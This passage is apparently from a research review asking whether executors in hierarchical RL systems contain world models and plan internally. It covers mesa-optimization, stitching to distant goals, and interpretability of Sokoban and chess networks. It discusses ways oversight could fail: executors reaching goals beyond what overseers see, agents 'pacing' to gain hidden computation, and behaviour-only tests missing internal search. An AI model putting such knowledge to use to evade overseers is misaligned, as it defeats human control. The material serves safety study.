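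Yamin, Deka and colleagues prove a more general version in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026). If an agent's memory holds enough information to estimate the values of a suitable set of one-step test goals, an observer can approximately decode from that memory what each action does in the current situation. An executor trained to score its next actions accurately could meet this condition even if it never looked two steps ahead.

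### The ordinary subgoal

Planners usually send subgoals like "reach the doorway." As a goal to be achieved eventually, this has depth 1, so Theorem 1 gives no limit. Theorem 2 doesn't cover it because it isn't due at the next step.

Such a goal requires no model if there is no deadline and there are no traps. Suppose a robot stands at the closed end of a corridor, ten squares from the doorway, and tosses a coin before each move to choose left or right. If it hits the end wall, it stays where it is. It will need 110 moves on average instead of 10, but it will reach the doorway with probability 1. Its failure rate by the theorem's measure is therefore zero, although its policy contains no information about the corridor.

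Random movement is still optimal when a longer list of places to visit gives the goal great depth. The coin-tossing robot will eventually reach the doorway, then the closed end, then the doorway again, however many times the list repeats. In Theorem 1, the agent needs to know the probabilities because it has to choose between bets.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and agents that cannot observe the full state, and proves that near-optimal agents of both kinds must still contain a world model. In the proof for partly hidden environments, the optimal agent picks the right bet with its first action and then moves at random. It may achieve its goal without being able to detect that it has.

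Randomness weakens the result somewhat. The failure rate must now be below 0.5, because an agent with a rate of 0.5 could choose between the two bets by coin toss every time and reveal nothing. For P = 0.5, a perfect agent and goals of depth 51, the limit on the error rises from 0.10 to about 0.18. Cifuentes also shows that an observer can use much simpler goals, each offering only two sequences, such as several successes in a row or several failures in a row.

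In a divided system, the planner normally chooses between alternative courses of action. If the planner compares the bets and sends the executor one destination at a time, the system as a whole must contain the information that Theorem 1 requires, but all of it could be in the planner. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the executor needs any of it.

Cifuentes's result also depends on the goals being about the true state of the environment. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, it may not need a model. In the extreme case where every state looks the same, an agent can be optimal for such goals and contain no information about what its actions do. HIRO's subgoals concern observations, so the exception could apply to real executors, though their observations are usually much more informative than in the extreme case.

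### Deadlines and traps

Real executors rarely have unlimited time. If the robot in the corridor has to reach the doorway within ten moves, choosing each move by coin toss succeeds once in 1,024 attempts, while always moving towards the doorway succeeds every time. To succeed reliably, the policy has to contain some information about the corridor. A discount factor has a similar but gentler effect.

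*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) calculates how much information an agent's policy provides about its environment when the agent is optimal for a single reward function. This includes discounted rewards and rewards over a fixed period. If all possible environments were equally likely beforehand, knowing the policy gives exactly S × log₂ A bits of information about the environment, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. Each bit halves the possibilities. For 20 states and 5 actions, the total is about 46 bits, whereas a complete model of the same environment would require 1,900 separate probabilities. A policy for one destination is therefore a very partial model, and it can be a table that lists the best action in each state.

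An executor that serves a planner is given many destinations, and it often has Q values for all of them. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, show that such values can contain a complete model of the world. Ordinary Q-learning uses observed transitions to find values. Letcher and colleagues do the reverse, using the agent's values to find the transitions that would make those values consistent with one another.

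Suppose a robot is at a junction in a building where moves always work, and an observer wants to know where its "forward" action leads. The discount factor is 0.9, and a destination one step away has a value of 1. Squares B and C are both three steps from the doorway, so both have a value of 0.81 when the doorway is the goal. Moving forward has a Q value of 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73 for that goal, so it could lead to either square. But B is one step from the charger and C is five steps away, so their values are 1 and 0.66 when the charger is the goal. If moving forward has a Q value of 0.90 for the charger, it must lead to B, since C would give 0.59.

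One goal is enough to recover a model of the world if the outcomes of actions aren't random, there are finitely many states, and no two states tie. When outcomes are random, Letcher and colleagues' guarantee requires roughly as many suitably varied goals as there are states, though in practice they often needed fewer. They recovered almost perfect models of three versions of a four-room grid, using 1, 4 and 20 goals as the movements became more random.

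They also trained an agent to move a simulated robot arm to four target positions, then extracted a model from its Q values. A new policy trained only inside that model could make the arm reach chosen speeds almost optimally, although the original agent had been trained only to reach positions. This is relevant to designs like HIRO, whose executor learns Q values for many subgoals. Training for a limited set of subgoals may leave an executor with information that is useful for quite different ones.

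Time pressure also puts the executor outside the conditions of the earlier theorems. Cifuentes warns that his result might no longer hold if goals penalized delay. An agent's choice between two bets would then depend on travel time as well as the odds, so an observer could no longer infer the probability from that choice as easily.

Irreversible moves have a similar double effect. Suppose the crate's route has four places where one push keeps the route open and another jams the crate for good. A robot that chooses between them at random delivers the crate once in 16 attempts on average. To deliver it reliably, the robot needs to have learned which push keeps the route open at each place. But Theorem 1 doesn't apply here, because it relies on repeated attempts and a jammed crate can't go back to the start.

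Knowing which push is better also doesn't require knowing the probabilities. The right choice is the same whether the good push succeeds 90% of the time and the bad one 20%, or 60% and 50%. For one building and one destination, a stored list of the correct pushes is enough.

### From containing a model to using one

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves that the agent's policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The observer extracts the model, and the agent might never carry out a similar calculation. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" remains ambiguous, and that one can regard even a policy for choosing actions as containing an implicit model.

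Suppose an engineer calculates the best first turn for every value of k in the ramp example and stores the answers in a table. A robot that looks up its turn in this table will pass the observer's test, and the observer will recover the correct probability. But the robot never represents a possible future or compares two outcomes when it acts, so it would fail Bush and colleagues' test for planning.

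So a world model removes one obstacle to internal planning, since the network already has the information that a search would need. Storage limits may also matter. Cifuentes notes that the number of goals in Theorem 1 grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so no table could hold an answer for each one. An agent that handled such a range would have to compute many of its answers from something more compact than a table. It could do this by searching, but it could also use a formula, for example by comparing k with ten times the probability of getting up the ramp.

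### Why training might favour an internal search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known analysis of when training produces a search. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. The definition depends on how the system works, not on how well it performs. A bottle cap is very good at keeping water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching beforehand and the cap itself runs no search.

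Training is a search through possible network weights. Hubinger and colleagues ask when it will produce a network that does some of the searching itself. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer. They treat optimisation as a limited resource measured in bits, where each bit halves the remaining options. Training can use its bits to tune the network's responses directly, or to build a search that the network then runs.

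Suppose that an environment contains N different situations and each needs its own policy. Training has a total of B bits to spend. Building a search that contributes x bits in each situation costs f(x), and training divides whatever is left among all N situations. The total for each situation is:

(B − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose B = 1,000, each bit of search takes 10 bits to build, and the network has time for at most 20 bits of search. With five situations, training gets 200 bits per situation if it builds no search and 180 if it builds the largest one. With 100 situations, it gets 10 bits without search and 28 with the largest one. Search gives more bits once there are more than ten situations. As variety increases, each tuned response gets fewer bits, while a search can be used in full on whichever situation comes up. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and its assumption that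 situations have nothing in common is clearly too strong.

A search can also be a compact way to store good behaviour. In a maze with 1,000 junctions and two choices at each, a list of turns takes 1,000 bits, while a general method for finding paths stays the same size however long the maze is. If training favours simple solutions strongly enough, it might produce such a method even when the network is trained on only one maze. Larger networks can represent more kinds of algorithms, which makes a search more likely to be among them. Memory also helps, because the network can save partial results and continue from them at the next step.

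### Why training might not

Developers often spend far more computation on training a network than on running it once. Hubinger and colleagues think that for many systems this favours doing the optimisation in training and leaving the network with well-tuned responses. Search adds nothing on some tasks, such as tic-tac-toe, where simple rules are enough for perfect play. A table that learns each answer separately can never become an optimiser.

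Training also has to be able to produce a network that searches. Most methods improve a network in small steps, keeping changes that help immediately. Search needs several parts, such as ways to propose actions, predict their results and compare them. If these parts don't help until most of them are in place, training may never assemble them. Penalties for slow computation also discourage search, because they reward working out useful rules in advance.

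Hubinger and colleagues offered these as theoretical considerations, without experiments, and expected learned search mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. Later results are mixed. Bush and colleagues' Sokoban agent shows that ordinary model-free training can produce internal planning. Hubinger and colleagues also suggested that a simple learned agent would plausibly need something like a tree search to play chess well. Leela's network, however, plays well without a search program, though it may look ahead somewhat internally.

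They suggest that restricting a system to narrow tasks makes learned search less likely, and that building an explicit search into a system reduces the benefit of learning another. Both points apply particularly to executors. A planner that runs its own search and sends the executor short, simple subgoals provides the explicit search and keeps the executor's tasks narrow. For example, "Move to the next square" calls for nearly the same response everywhere in a building, so N stays small.

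However, N depends on how many different responses the subgoals require, not on how short they are. An executor that has to deliver any crate to any nearby doorway, past shelves in unfamiliar arrangements, has to solve a new problem each time. If some pushes are irreversible, it also can't rely on trying again. So engineers who widen the range of subgoals to make an executor more useful also increase the advantage of internal search.

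## Does an executor trained on nearby goals stay limited to them?

Training an executor only on goals a few steps away is one way to keep its tasks simple. A warehouse robot might practise moving between neighbouring shelves but never crossing the building. If it could make only these short trips, every long journey would depend on the planner's subgoals, which an overseer can read.

Some training methods do leave an executor limited to nearby goals, but researchers regard this as a defect and have made progress in removing it. They study goal-conditioned policies, and most executors are policies of this kind, so the findings apply fairly directly. The main reservation is that most of the experiments were in simulated mazes.

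### Goal-conditioned imitation

The simplest way to train a goal-conditioned policy is to have it imitate recordings. Each recording is a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions. Engineers pick a state s from a trajectory, the action a that followed it, and a later state in the same trajectory, which they treat as the goal g. Training then makes the recorded action more likely:

maximise E[log π(a | s, g)]

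Like hindsight relabelling, this method treats whatever the recording reached as the goal. It needs no rewards or value function, and it is more stable than many reinforcement learning methods.

The policy trains only on pairs of a state and a goal from the same recorded trajectory. If all the trajectories are short, all the goals are nearby. To reach more distant goals, the policy would have to combine parts of separate trajectories into a route that no single trajectory contains. Researchers call this stitching.

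### Joining two routes

Lei, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization*, illustrate the problem with two recordings:

- s₀ → s₂ → s₃
- s₁ → s₂ → g

A robot at s₀ now has to reach g. It can go right to s₄, which is the wrong way, or up to s₂ and then on to g. The recordings contain both halves of the route through s₂.

An imitation policy has been trained to go up from s₀ when the goal is s₂ or s₃, but none of its training examples pair s₀ with g. Lei and colleagues argue that it will tend to go right, because it associates going up with s₃. The example doesn't quite support this, since up is the only action recorded at s₀ and a network might choose it for any goal. *Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar example to make a more cautious claim,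 that training doesn't guarantee the right action for such a pair. If other recordings went right from s₀, the policy would have to choose between up and right based on the goal, and it has never learned which action g requires there.

Temporal-difference learning, which updates each state's value using the value of the next state, can solve the problem. Suppose the reward for entering g is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. The robot learns from the second recording that moving from s₂ to g is worth 1. The first recording contains the move up from s₀ to s₂, so the robot learns that this move is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, even though that recording went on to s₃.

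HIRO's executor learns its Q values with this kind of update, so it might learn to reach distant goals even if every subgoal in training were close. For this to work, the recorded trajectories also have to overlap. In realistic environments they almost never pass through exactly the same state, so the network has to give similar values to similar states.

### More recordings of the same kind

Ghugare and colleagues define stitching as a form of combinatorial generalization, which means success on pairs of familiar states and goals that never appeared together in training. They specify these pairs using an imagined blended policy, which chooses each action in a state as often as it appears there in the recordings. In the example, the blended policy goes up from s₀ and then, at s₂, moves on to g half the time, so it can get from s₀ to g although neither recording does. The measure compares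 a policy's success on pairs from within single recordings with its success on pairs that the blended policy can connect.

They prove that these two sets of pairs can differ even with unlimited data from the same sources. A million more copies of the two recordings would still contain no run from s₀ to g.

Ghugare and colleagues found that most of the start and goal pairs in earlier maze tests already appeared together in the training data, so the success of imitation methods on those tests didn't show that they could stitch. They collected new data in which each source moved only within its own region of a maze, then tested policies on goals in other regions. RvS, an imitation method that uses a simple fully connected network, struggled, and so did Decision Transformer, which also receives the history of earlier states and actions. Ten times as much data barely helped Decision Transformer,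 and adding layers had no effect.

Changing the training goals worked better. For each recorded goal, the researchers found a similar state in another trajectory and substituted a goal from later in that trajectory. In the example, "go up from s₀ to reach s₂" would become "go up from s₀ to reach g". This improved both methods on five of six maze tasks and raised performance by up to a factor of 2.5 across ten environments. The substitution requires knowing which states are close together, which can be difficult with camera images.

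### Narrowing the gap

Lei and colleagues instead give the imitation policy an extra input, an estimate of the chance of reaching the goal. When the policy acts, a network supplies the highest chance that the recordings support, and the policy chooses an action to match. On six mazes with a four-legged robot, their method scored 53 on average, compared with 21 for Decision Transformer and 72 for a method that uses temporal-difference learning. These mazes belong to the older collection that Ghugare and colleagues criticised, but Lei's method also improved imitation on Ghugare's new mazes.

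A different approach changes how the network represents goals. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy to imitate and also to predict its own internal representation of a later state. States along the same route then tend to have similar representations, so a distant goal gives the policy nearly the same input as a familiar waypoint. Each maze recording covered at most four cells. Over eight tasks, average success rose from 26% with plain imitation to 35%. Success still fell as goals got farther away, and no method could fully reach the distant goals in the largest mazes, which required joining about eight trajectories.

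In *Temporal Representation Alignment*, Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used a related technique on a real robot arm. The technique improved performance on unfamiliar combinations of steps by more than 40% across 13 tasks. When told to put the spoons on towels, the robot succeeded every time, while a robot trained by plain imitation succeeded in 20% of attempts. The system had no separate planner and used no reinforcement learning.

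The largest gains came from TD-Aug, which Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues introduced in *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (October 2026). They first train a world model that takes a state and an action and generates a state the agent might reach much later. The model learns by temporal differences, so its predictions can run from one recording into another. They then train the policy on a mixture of recorded goals and goals generated by the model.

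| Tasks | Imitation alone | With imagined goals |
|---|---:|---:|
| Four mazes, average | 31% | 79% |
| The largest of these mazes | 0% | 54% |
| Two mazes seen through a camera | 29% | 56% |
| Three object-manipulation tasks | 13% | 52% |

The maze recordings again covered at most four cells. Imagined goals from a model that could not stitch recordings together raised the average in the four mazes only to 37%, so the gain depended on goals that join separate recordings. In the manipulation tasks, each recording showed a single action, such as moving one cube or pressing one button, while the tests required several. With imagined goals, the policy did better than the 44% that plain imitation had reached with recordings of longer activity.

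### Larger networks

The size of the network can matter more than the learning method. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) compared temporal-difference and Monte Carlo methods for training agents to carry boxes to targets on a small grid. Monte Carlo methods learn from the outcomes of whole trajectories and have no explicit way of passing values from one trajectory to another.

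In one test, the agents trained with one of three boxes already on its target, then had to move all three. Most methods of both kinds did nearly as well as in training. Using a much larger value network narrowed the remaining gap for both kinds, and made more difference than the kind of method used. Ghugare and colleagues found no such benefit from adding layers, but their policy imitated fixed recordings, while these agents learned values and collected new experience as they trained.

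In a harder test, the agents learned to move boxes between neighbouring quarters of the grid and then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. A temporal-difference agent was almost perfect with one box but failed every time with four. It sometimes carried one box to the final quarter while others were still on the way, which produced an arrangement it had never encountered. So an executor may reach simple goals farther than those it trained on well before it can do the same for complicated ones.

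Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) found in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* that ability can also increase abruptly with network depth. A simulated humanoid with a 4-layer network fell or threw itself towards its goal, while one with 16 layers walked there. At 256 layers, it learned to vault over a wall. These agents did not train only on nearby goals, so the experiment doesn't measure stitching, but it suggests that an engineer can't safely predict a large executor's range from tests on a small one.

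### Goals and waypoints

*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Myers, Ji and Eysenbach, 2025) gives conditions under which training on nearby goals would be enough for reaching goals at any distance. It defines two properties.

A policy has planning invariance if it chooses the same action for a distant goal as for a waypoint that a planner would pick on the way there:

π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w), where w = PLAN(s, g)

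In the warehouse, the robot would push the crate west whether it was told to get the crate to the doorway or past the end of the shelf. Breaking the task into subgoals would not improve its choices.

A policy has horizon generalization if being optimal for all pairs of states closer than some distance c makes it optimal for all pairs.

The link between the two is a quasimetric, a type of distance that can differ by direction, as when a ramp is easier to go down than up. It still obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from s to g is never more than the distance from s to w plus the distance from w to g.

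Suppose a robot always takes the action that leaves it closest to its goal by this measure, and it already acts optimally for every goal less than 10 steps away. Its new goal is 18 steps away, with a waypoint halfway along the shortest route. The best action for the waypoint leaves the robot 8 steps from it, so at most 8 + 9 = 17 steps from the goal. No single step could bring it closer, so the same action is also best for the goal. The robot can now handle goals up to 18 steps away, and repeating the argument roughly doubles that distance each time. Myers and colleagues prove the general result. They also show that without planning invariance, success on nearby goals doesn't guarantee success on distant ones.

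The proof requires the policy to be optimal for nearby goals from every starting point, including all the places a longer route might cross, so it doesn't cover a route over a ramp if the robot has never practised on ramps. Planning invariance alone isn't enough either, because a robot that moves at random treats goals and waypoints alike but is bad at reaching both.

Real policies also make errors, which build up as the distance to the goal grows. Myers and colleagues therefore measure the fraction of its success rate that a policy keeps each time this distance doubles. In a simple navigation task, the fraction was about 0.5 for methods that use ordinary distances between internal representations and about 0.8 for a method built around a quasimetric. If those fractions stayed constant, a policy that always reached nearby goals would reach goals eight times as far away in about 13% of attempts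 with the ordinary distances and 51% with the quasimetric. Policies with more planning invariance generally kept more of their success.

They also trained a simulated four-legged robot on goals at most 10 metres away. With several methods, the robot could reach some goals farther away, but no method generalized perfectly. Quasimetrics don't always help. In the box-carrying tests, Bortkiewicz and colleagues found that using one reduced success and widened the gap between training and test performance. They suggest that it added needless complexity, because every route on their grid is equally long in both directions.

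### Reasons to keep an executor short-ranged

Training on more distant goals can make a policy worse at reaching nearby ones. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, gave policies a perfect planner that supplied only nearby subgoals, and varied the distance of the goals in training. The decline was large for imitation policies and smaller for policies trained by reinforcement learning.

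Their explanation is that a distant goal reveals little about the next action. A robot can place three objects in six orders that all end in the same arrangement, so a picture of that arrangement doesn't show which object to pick up first. A policy trained on many such goals learns to rely more on its current state and less on the goal, even when the goal is close. This makes it a worse executor, so developers have a reason unrelated to oversight to train on nearby goals.

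A short-range executor may still be used to build a system with a longer range. Zhou and colleagues used short-range policies to teach long-range ones, and they raised success on a three-cube task from 4% to 30% by also transferring the teacher's sensitivity to its inputs. A system can also combine a short-range policy with long-range values. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) distinguishes a policy's horizon from its value function's, and one method it tests shortens only the policy's. An executor trained this way receives nearby subgoals, but the value function used to train it covers distant goals.

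Training an executor only on nearby goals is therefore weak evidence that it can reach only nearby goals in use. Engineers would have to test it on distant goals, and retest it whenever they changed the training method, the recordings or the size of the network. They could also block any subgoal beyond a set distance, but the network would keep any longer-range ability it had learned.

### Reaching distant goals without a search

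An executor that crosses the whole building after training on short runs may still not plan internally. In the two-recording example, the stored value of 0.9 is enough to send the robot up from s₀, without any representation of the later move to g. Representations that make a distant goal resemble a waypoint can also let an executor reach that goal without planning internally.

TD-Aug uses a world model only to produce training goals. When the policy acts, it chooses its actions directly from the current state and the goal. Lawson and colleagues prove that training only on perfect imagined goals would be equivalent to imitating the recorded actions, with more weight on those most valuable for reaching each goal. By the definitions used here, TD-Aug uses background planning during training and stored planning afterwards.

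These experiments measured whether policies reached their goals, not whether the networks formed and compared possible future actions. Planning invariance can't show whether a network does this, because every optimal policy has that property with respect to an optimal planner. A network that searched perfectly and one that recalled perfect values would each choose the same action whether its goal was the doorway or the waypoint.

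## Do game-playing networks trained to pick one move learn to look ahead?

Success rates can't show whether a network plans internally or recalls stored answers, so researchers have looked inside two game-playing networks, one for Sokoban and one for chess. Each outputs only its next move, without running a search program. Yet both represent moves several turns ahead, and these representations affect which move they choose now.

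The Sokoban agent learned by trial and error from rewards for solving whole puzzles, whereas the chess network learned to imitate the results of an explicit search. Neither received short subgoals from a planner, so the findings apply only indirectly to an executor.

### The Sokoban agent

In most of these experiments, a Sokoban level is an 8-by-8 area with walls, four boxes and four targets. The player has to push every box onto a target and can't pull boxes, so a single bad push can make the level unsolvable.

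Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, asked whether a network with no built-in planning machinery could learn to play well. Their network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has a memory laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square. Three layers update this memory, each combining the numbers at a square with those at neighbouring squares. Before each move, the network runs all three layers three times, making nine updates in a row. Each run through the three layers is called a "tick". The network carries its memory over to the next move.

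Training was model-free. The agent received 10 points for solving a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target and −1 for pushing one off, with a small penalty for every step. Pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target earned a point quickly, but it could prevent the agent from earning the 10 points for solving the level.

After a billion steps of training, the DRC agent solved 99% of levels it had never seen. Another agent, which used a learned model to simulate possible futures, solved 84%. The DRC agent was trained on levels with four boxes, and its success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven.

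Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, and one of their criteria was that a planner should benefit from extra time. They held the agent still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept running. Success on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%. A simpler network whose memory did not follow the board's layout did not improve. These results are consistent with planning, but an agent might also need several passes to apply a complicated set of learned rules, so behaviour alone couldn't show whether the agent was planning.

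### Reading the routes

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC agent and used linear probes to look for two kinds of information about each square: the direction in which a box would next leave it, if one ever did, and the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Both labels depended on what the agent did later, so the researchers could assign them only after the episode ended.

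Each probe read the 32 numbers at one square in one layer and chose among five answers. With only 160 weights, it had little capacity to work out a route by itself. The probes far outperformed probes that read the board directly. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to a probe's input helped a lot when it read the board but hardly at all when it read the network's memory, so the network seems to have stored its predictions about each square at that square.

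When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In their examples, routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once. The researchers also held the agent still for five steps, or 15 ticks. During that time, the arrows became better predictions of the agent's later moves, although the board had not changed. This improvement would not be expected if the agent simply recalled a finished route.

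Bush and colleagues then tested whether the agent used these routes. They built 200 levels with a short and a long way for the agent to walk, and another 200 with a short and a long way to push a box. They changed the network's memory to mark the short way as unused and point the agent towards the long one. An intervention counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level the long way. Depending on the layer, the interventions succeeded in 90% to 99% of the walking levels and 56% to 81% of the box levels. Random changes of similar size succeeded in 4% to 34% of levels.

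Those levels were simple and the researchers had made them by hand. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on standard hard levels, which a greedy player cannot solve. Their probe predicted box pushes 50 steps in advance with over 90% accuracy. They also made a more precise change to the memory:

h′ = h + max(0, α − p·h) × p/‖p‖²

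Here h is the list of numbers at a square, p is the probe's direction for a move such as "up", and p·h is the probe's score for that move. The formula makes the smallest change to h that raises the score to α. If α is 30, a score of 12 rises by 18, and a score already above 30 stays the same.

On average, this redirected the box as intended 49% of the time. Many of the failures came from pushes that would have jammed the box, which the agent tended not to make even when the researchers wrote them into its memory. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any one worked without an obvious jam, the figure rose to 82.5%. Changing the agent's own walking directions in the same way worked much less often, at 7% and 21% on the same two measures. The agent's plan therefore seems to consist mainly of box movements.

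### Time to think

Holding the agent still for six steps raised its success rate by 4.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues looked at the levels it solved only with this extra time. Without the extra time, the agent pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early. The extra time let it delay this easy point and avoid blocking the level.

The agent also sometimes gained time on its own by walking in a circle without touching a box, although each step carried a penalty. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing. They measured the quality of the agent's plan by the probe's F1 score, which is lower when the probe reports false moves or misses real ones. At the start of a circle, the score was 51%, compared with 68% at the same point in other episodes. It then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 elsewhere.

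Two further experiments support the idea that the agent paces to gain computation. When the researchers held it still for the first six steps, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. They also trained versions of the agent with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving, and these versions replaced many of their circles with waiting.

Limiting an executor's computation per move may not stop it from planning. If it has a memory and no limit on its number of moves, it can pace, using some of those moves to work out a plan.

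### How the weights build and prune a route

Probes show that the network represents a route, but not how it makes one. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, used the weights of a DRC network to work out much of how it makes a route. The network's memory consists of 96 grids, called channels, split evenly across three layers. Each channel holds one number for every square of the board.

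The researchers inspected all 96 channels and classed 59 as path channels. In a channel for "right", for example, a high number on a square means the agent will push a box right if one is there. Of the 59, 20 represent box movements, 10 represent the agent's movements, and 29 combine several directions. The other 37 include channels for the next action, channels for the positions of targets, and 21 that the researchers couldn't interpret.

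Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover pushes from about ten to fifty steps ahead. The network needs both when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel holds the later push until the earlier one is over, and then the information moves into a short-term channel.

The network starts a route by marking squares near the boxes and targets. Its weights then extend the marks one square at a time along the line of the push. Suppose a box stands on the first of seven squares in a row, and the target is the seventh. The complete route has a "push right" mark on each of the first six squares. If the network starts with marks on squares 1 and 6 and extends from both ends, it adds 2 and 5, then 3 and 4, finishing in two updates instead of the five it would need if it extended from the box alone.

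Other weights let a route turn a corner by passing a mark from one direction's channel to another's. They are weaker than the weights for straight lines, so a route usually turns only when it can't continue straight. Together, the two sets of weights encode where a box will be after each kind of push, which is part of a world model, even though the agent trained without one.

Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which stop a route from growing through them. The same weights that extend a route also carry these negative numbers back along it. In one level, a route grew backward from the target, passed a junction and ran into a wall. The negative number at the wall spread back and weakened the route. Another branch from the junction, which led to the box, then became active. When the researchers made the numbers at the wall positive, the network drew a route straight through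 it.

They repeated this change on cases from 512 levels in which a negative number seemed to be erasing part of a route. The change protected the route in 85% of cases in long-term channels and 49% in short-term ones. Negative numbers in short-term channels also have other uses, such as choosing between directions. If two directions are active on the same square, each reduces the other, and soon only the stronger one remains active.

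To find out how much the agent depends on these channels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a channel had carried over from earlier and let the network recompute it from the current board. This removes a stored plan but leaves the network's immediate response to what is on the board. They used medium-difficulty levels:

| Channels erased | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---:|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
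| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

Erasing 37 path channels did about four times as much damage as erasing the same number of other channels, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference. The 10.5% fall suggests that some information the agent needs from earlier steps lies outside the path channels.

The researchers then examined four more independently trained DRC networks, labeling their channels automatically. All four had short-term and long-term path channels and weights that extend routes in both directions, and most showed the same competition between directions. Training this design on Sokoban therefore consistently produces this way of finding routes, but other designs may learn something different.

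In the main network, the competition between directions was already in place after 19 million steps, less than 1% of training, so stopping training early would not have been a reliable way to prevent planning in this agent.

### Does the agent evaluate its routes?

The Sokoban experiments give strong evidence that the agent forms and uses plans. It is harder to establish the remaining condition for internal planning, that the agent evaluates its plans by their consequences. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that the agent did not search among several plans for the best one. They could not find a value for each plan in its memory, and the thinking time a level needed did not match the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

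The 2025 work found that in some levels, two routes for the same box were active at once and then competed. It also found that a predicted collision with a wall can weaken an earlier choice and let another replace it. This is a simple form of evaluation, so it is now reasonable to say that the agent meets all three conditions.

Training penalized each step, so shorter routes earned more reward, but the agent's internal standard is slightly different. It tends to choose the first route that connects a box to a target. That route is usually the shortest because routes grow gradually, but the numbers in the path channels don't measure length.

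Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7. When they edited the agent's starting memory so that each route had two squares left to fill in, the agent took the longer route. When they left three squares on the longer route and two on the shorter, it took the shorter.

They describe the agent as a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a network that runs its own search. The term fits fairly well, although the agent's preference for short routes is implicit in how routes grow, not something the network calculates. On ordinary levels, the shortest route is nearly always the first to connect, so an engineer who only watched the agent play would be unlikely to notice which rule it follows. Tests of executors that rely only on watching their behavior could miss similar differences.

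The account of the agent doesn't yet explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why moving it by one square sometimes changes which route it picks.

Understanding the weights allowed the researchers to extend the agent's range. On boards much larger than those in training, the marks fade as a route gets longer. The network could solve one winding level at 20 by 20 squares but failed at 30 by 30. The limit came from the strength of the weights that maintain its memory. After the researchers multiplied those weights by 1.2, the network solved the level at sizes up to 40 by 40.

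### Future moves in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero normally combines a network with a tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone. It is a transformer, the design that most language models use, and it keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. The network processes a position in a single pass through its 15 layers and gives a probability for each legal move. Without a search, it is rated above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess.

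The researchers used puzzles with a single winning first move. In one, White moves a knight to the square g6, a black pawn takes it, and White moves a rook to h4, giving checkmate. The researchers count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept only the roughly 22,500 that the full Leela network solved and a weaker version did not.

If the network looks ahead, it should contain information about the rook move before the knight moves. Jenner and colleagues guessed that this information would be stored at the rook's destination square, h4, and found three kinds of evidence for this.

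Their first method, activation patching, uses an original board and a copy with a small change, such as one missing piece, that alters the best move but barely affects the weaker network. The researchers run the full network on the original board but replace the activations at one square in one layer with those from the altered board. If the network then gives the right move a lower probability, the activations at that square mattered.

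They measured how much each patch reduced the log odds of the right move, ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is the move's probability. In layer 10, patching the destination of the third move reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the altered square or the destination of the first move also had a large effect, as one would expect. The most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would take a probability from 50% to 37%.

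The second kind of evidence comes from attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information between positions, which here are squares of the board. One head in layer 12 often carried information from the third move's destination square back to the first move's destination square. For each board, this head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. Setting the weight connecting those two destinations to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, while setting the other 4,095 to zero had much less effect.

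Other heads follow the movements of knights, bishops or rooks. In the example, the rook heads could carry information about what a rook on h4 would attack. When the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's destination square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested.

Finally, they trained a probe to predict the third move's destination from Leela's activations and the first move's destination. It was right 92% of the time. The same kind of probe on a network with random weights was right 15% of the time, so most of the information must have come from Leela's training.

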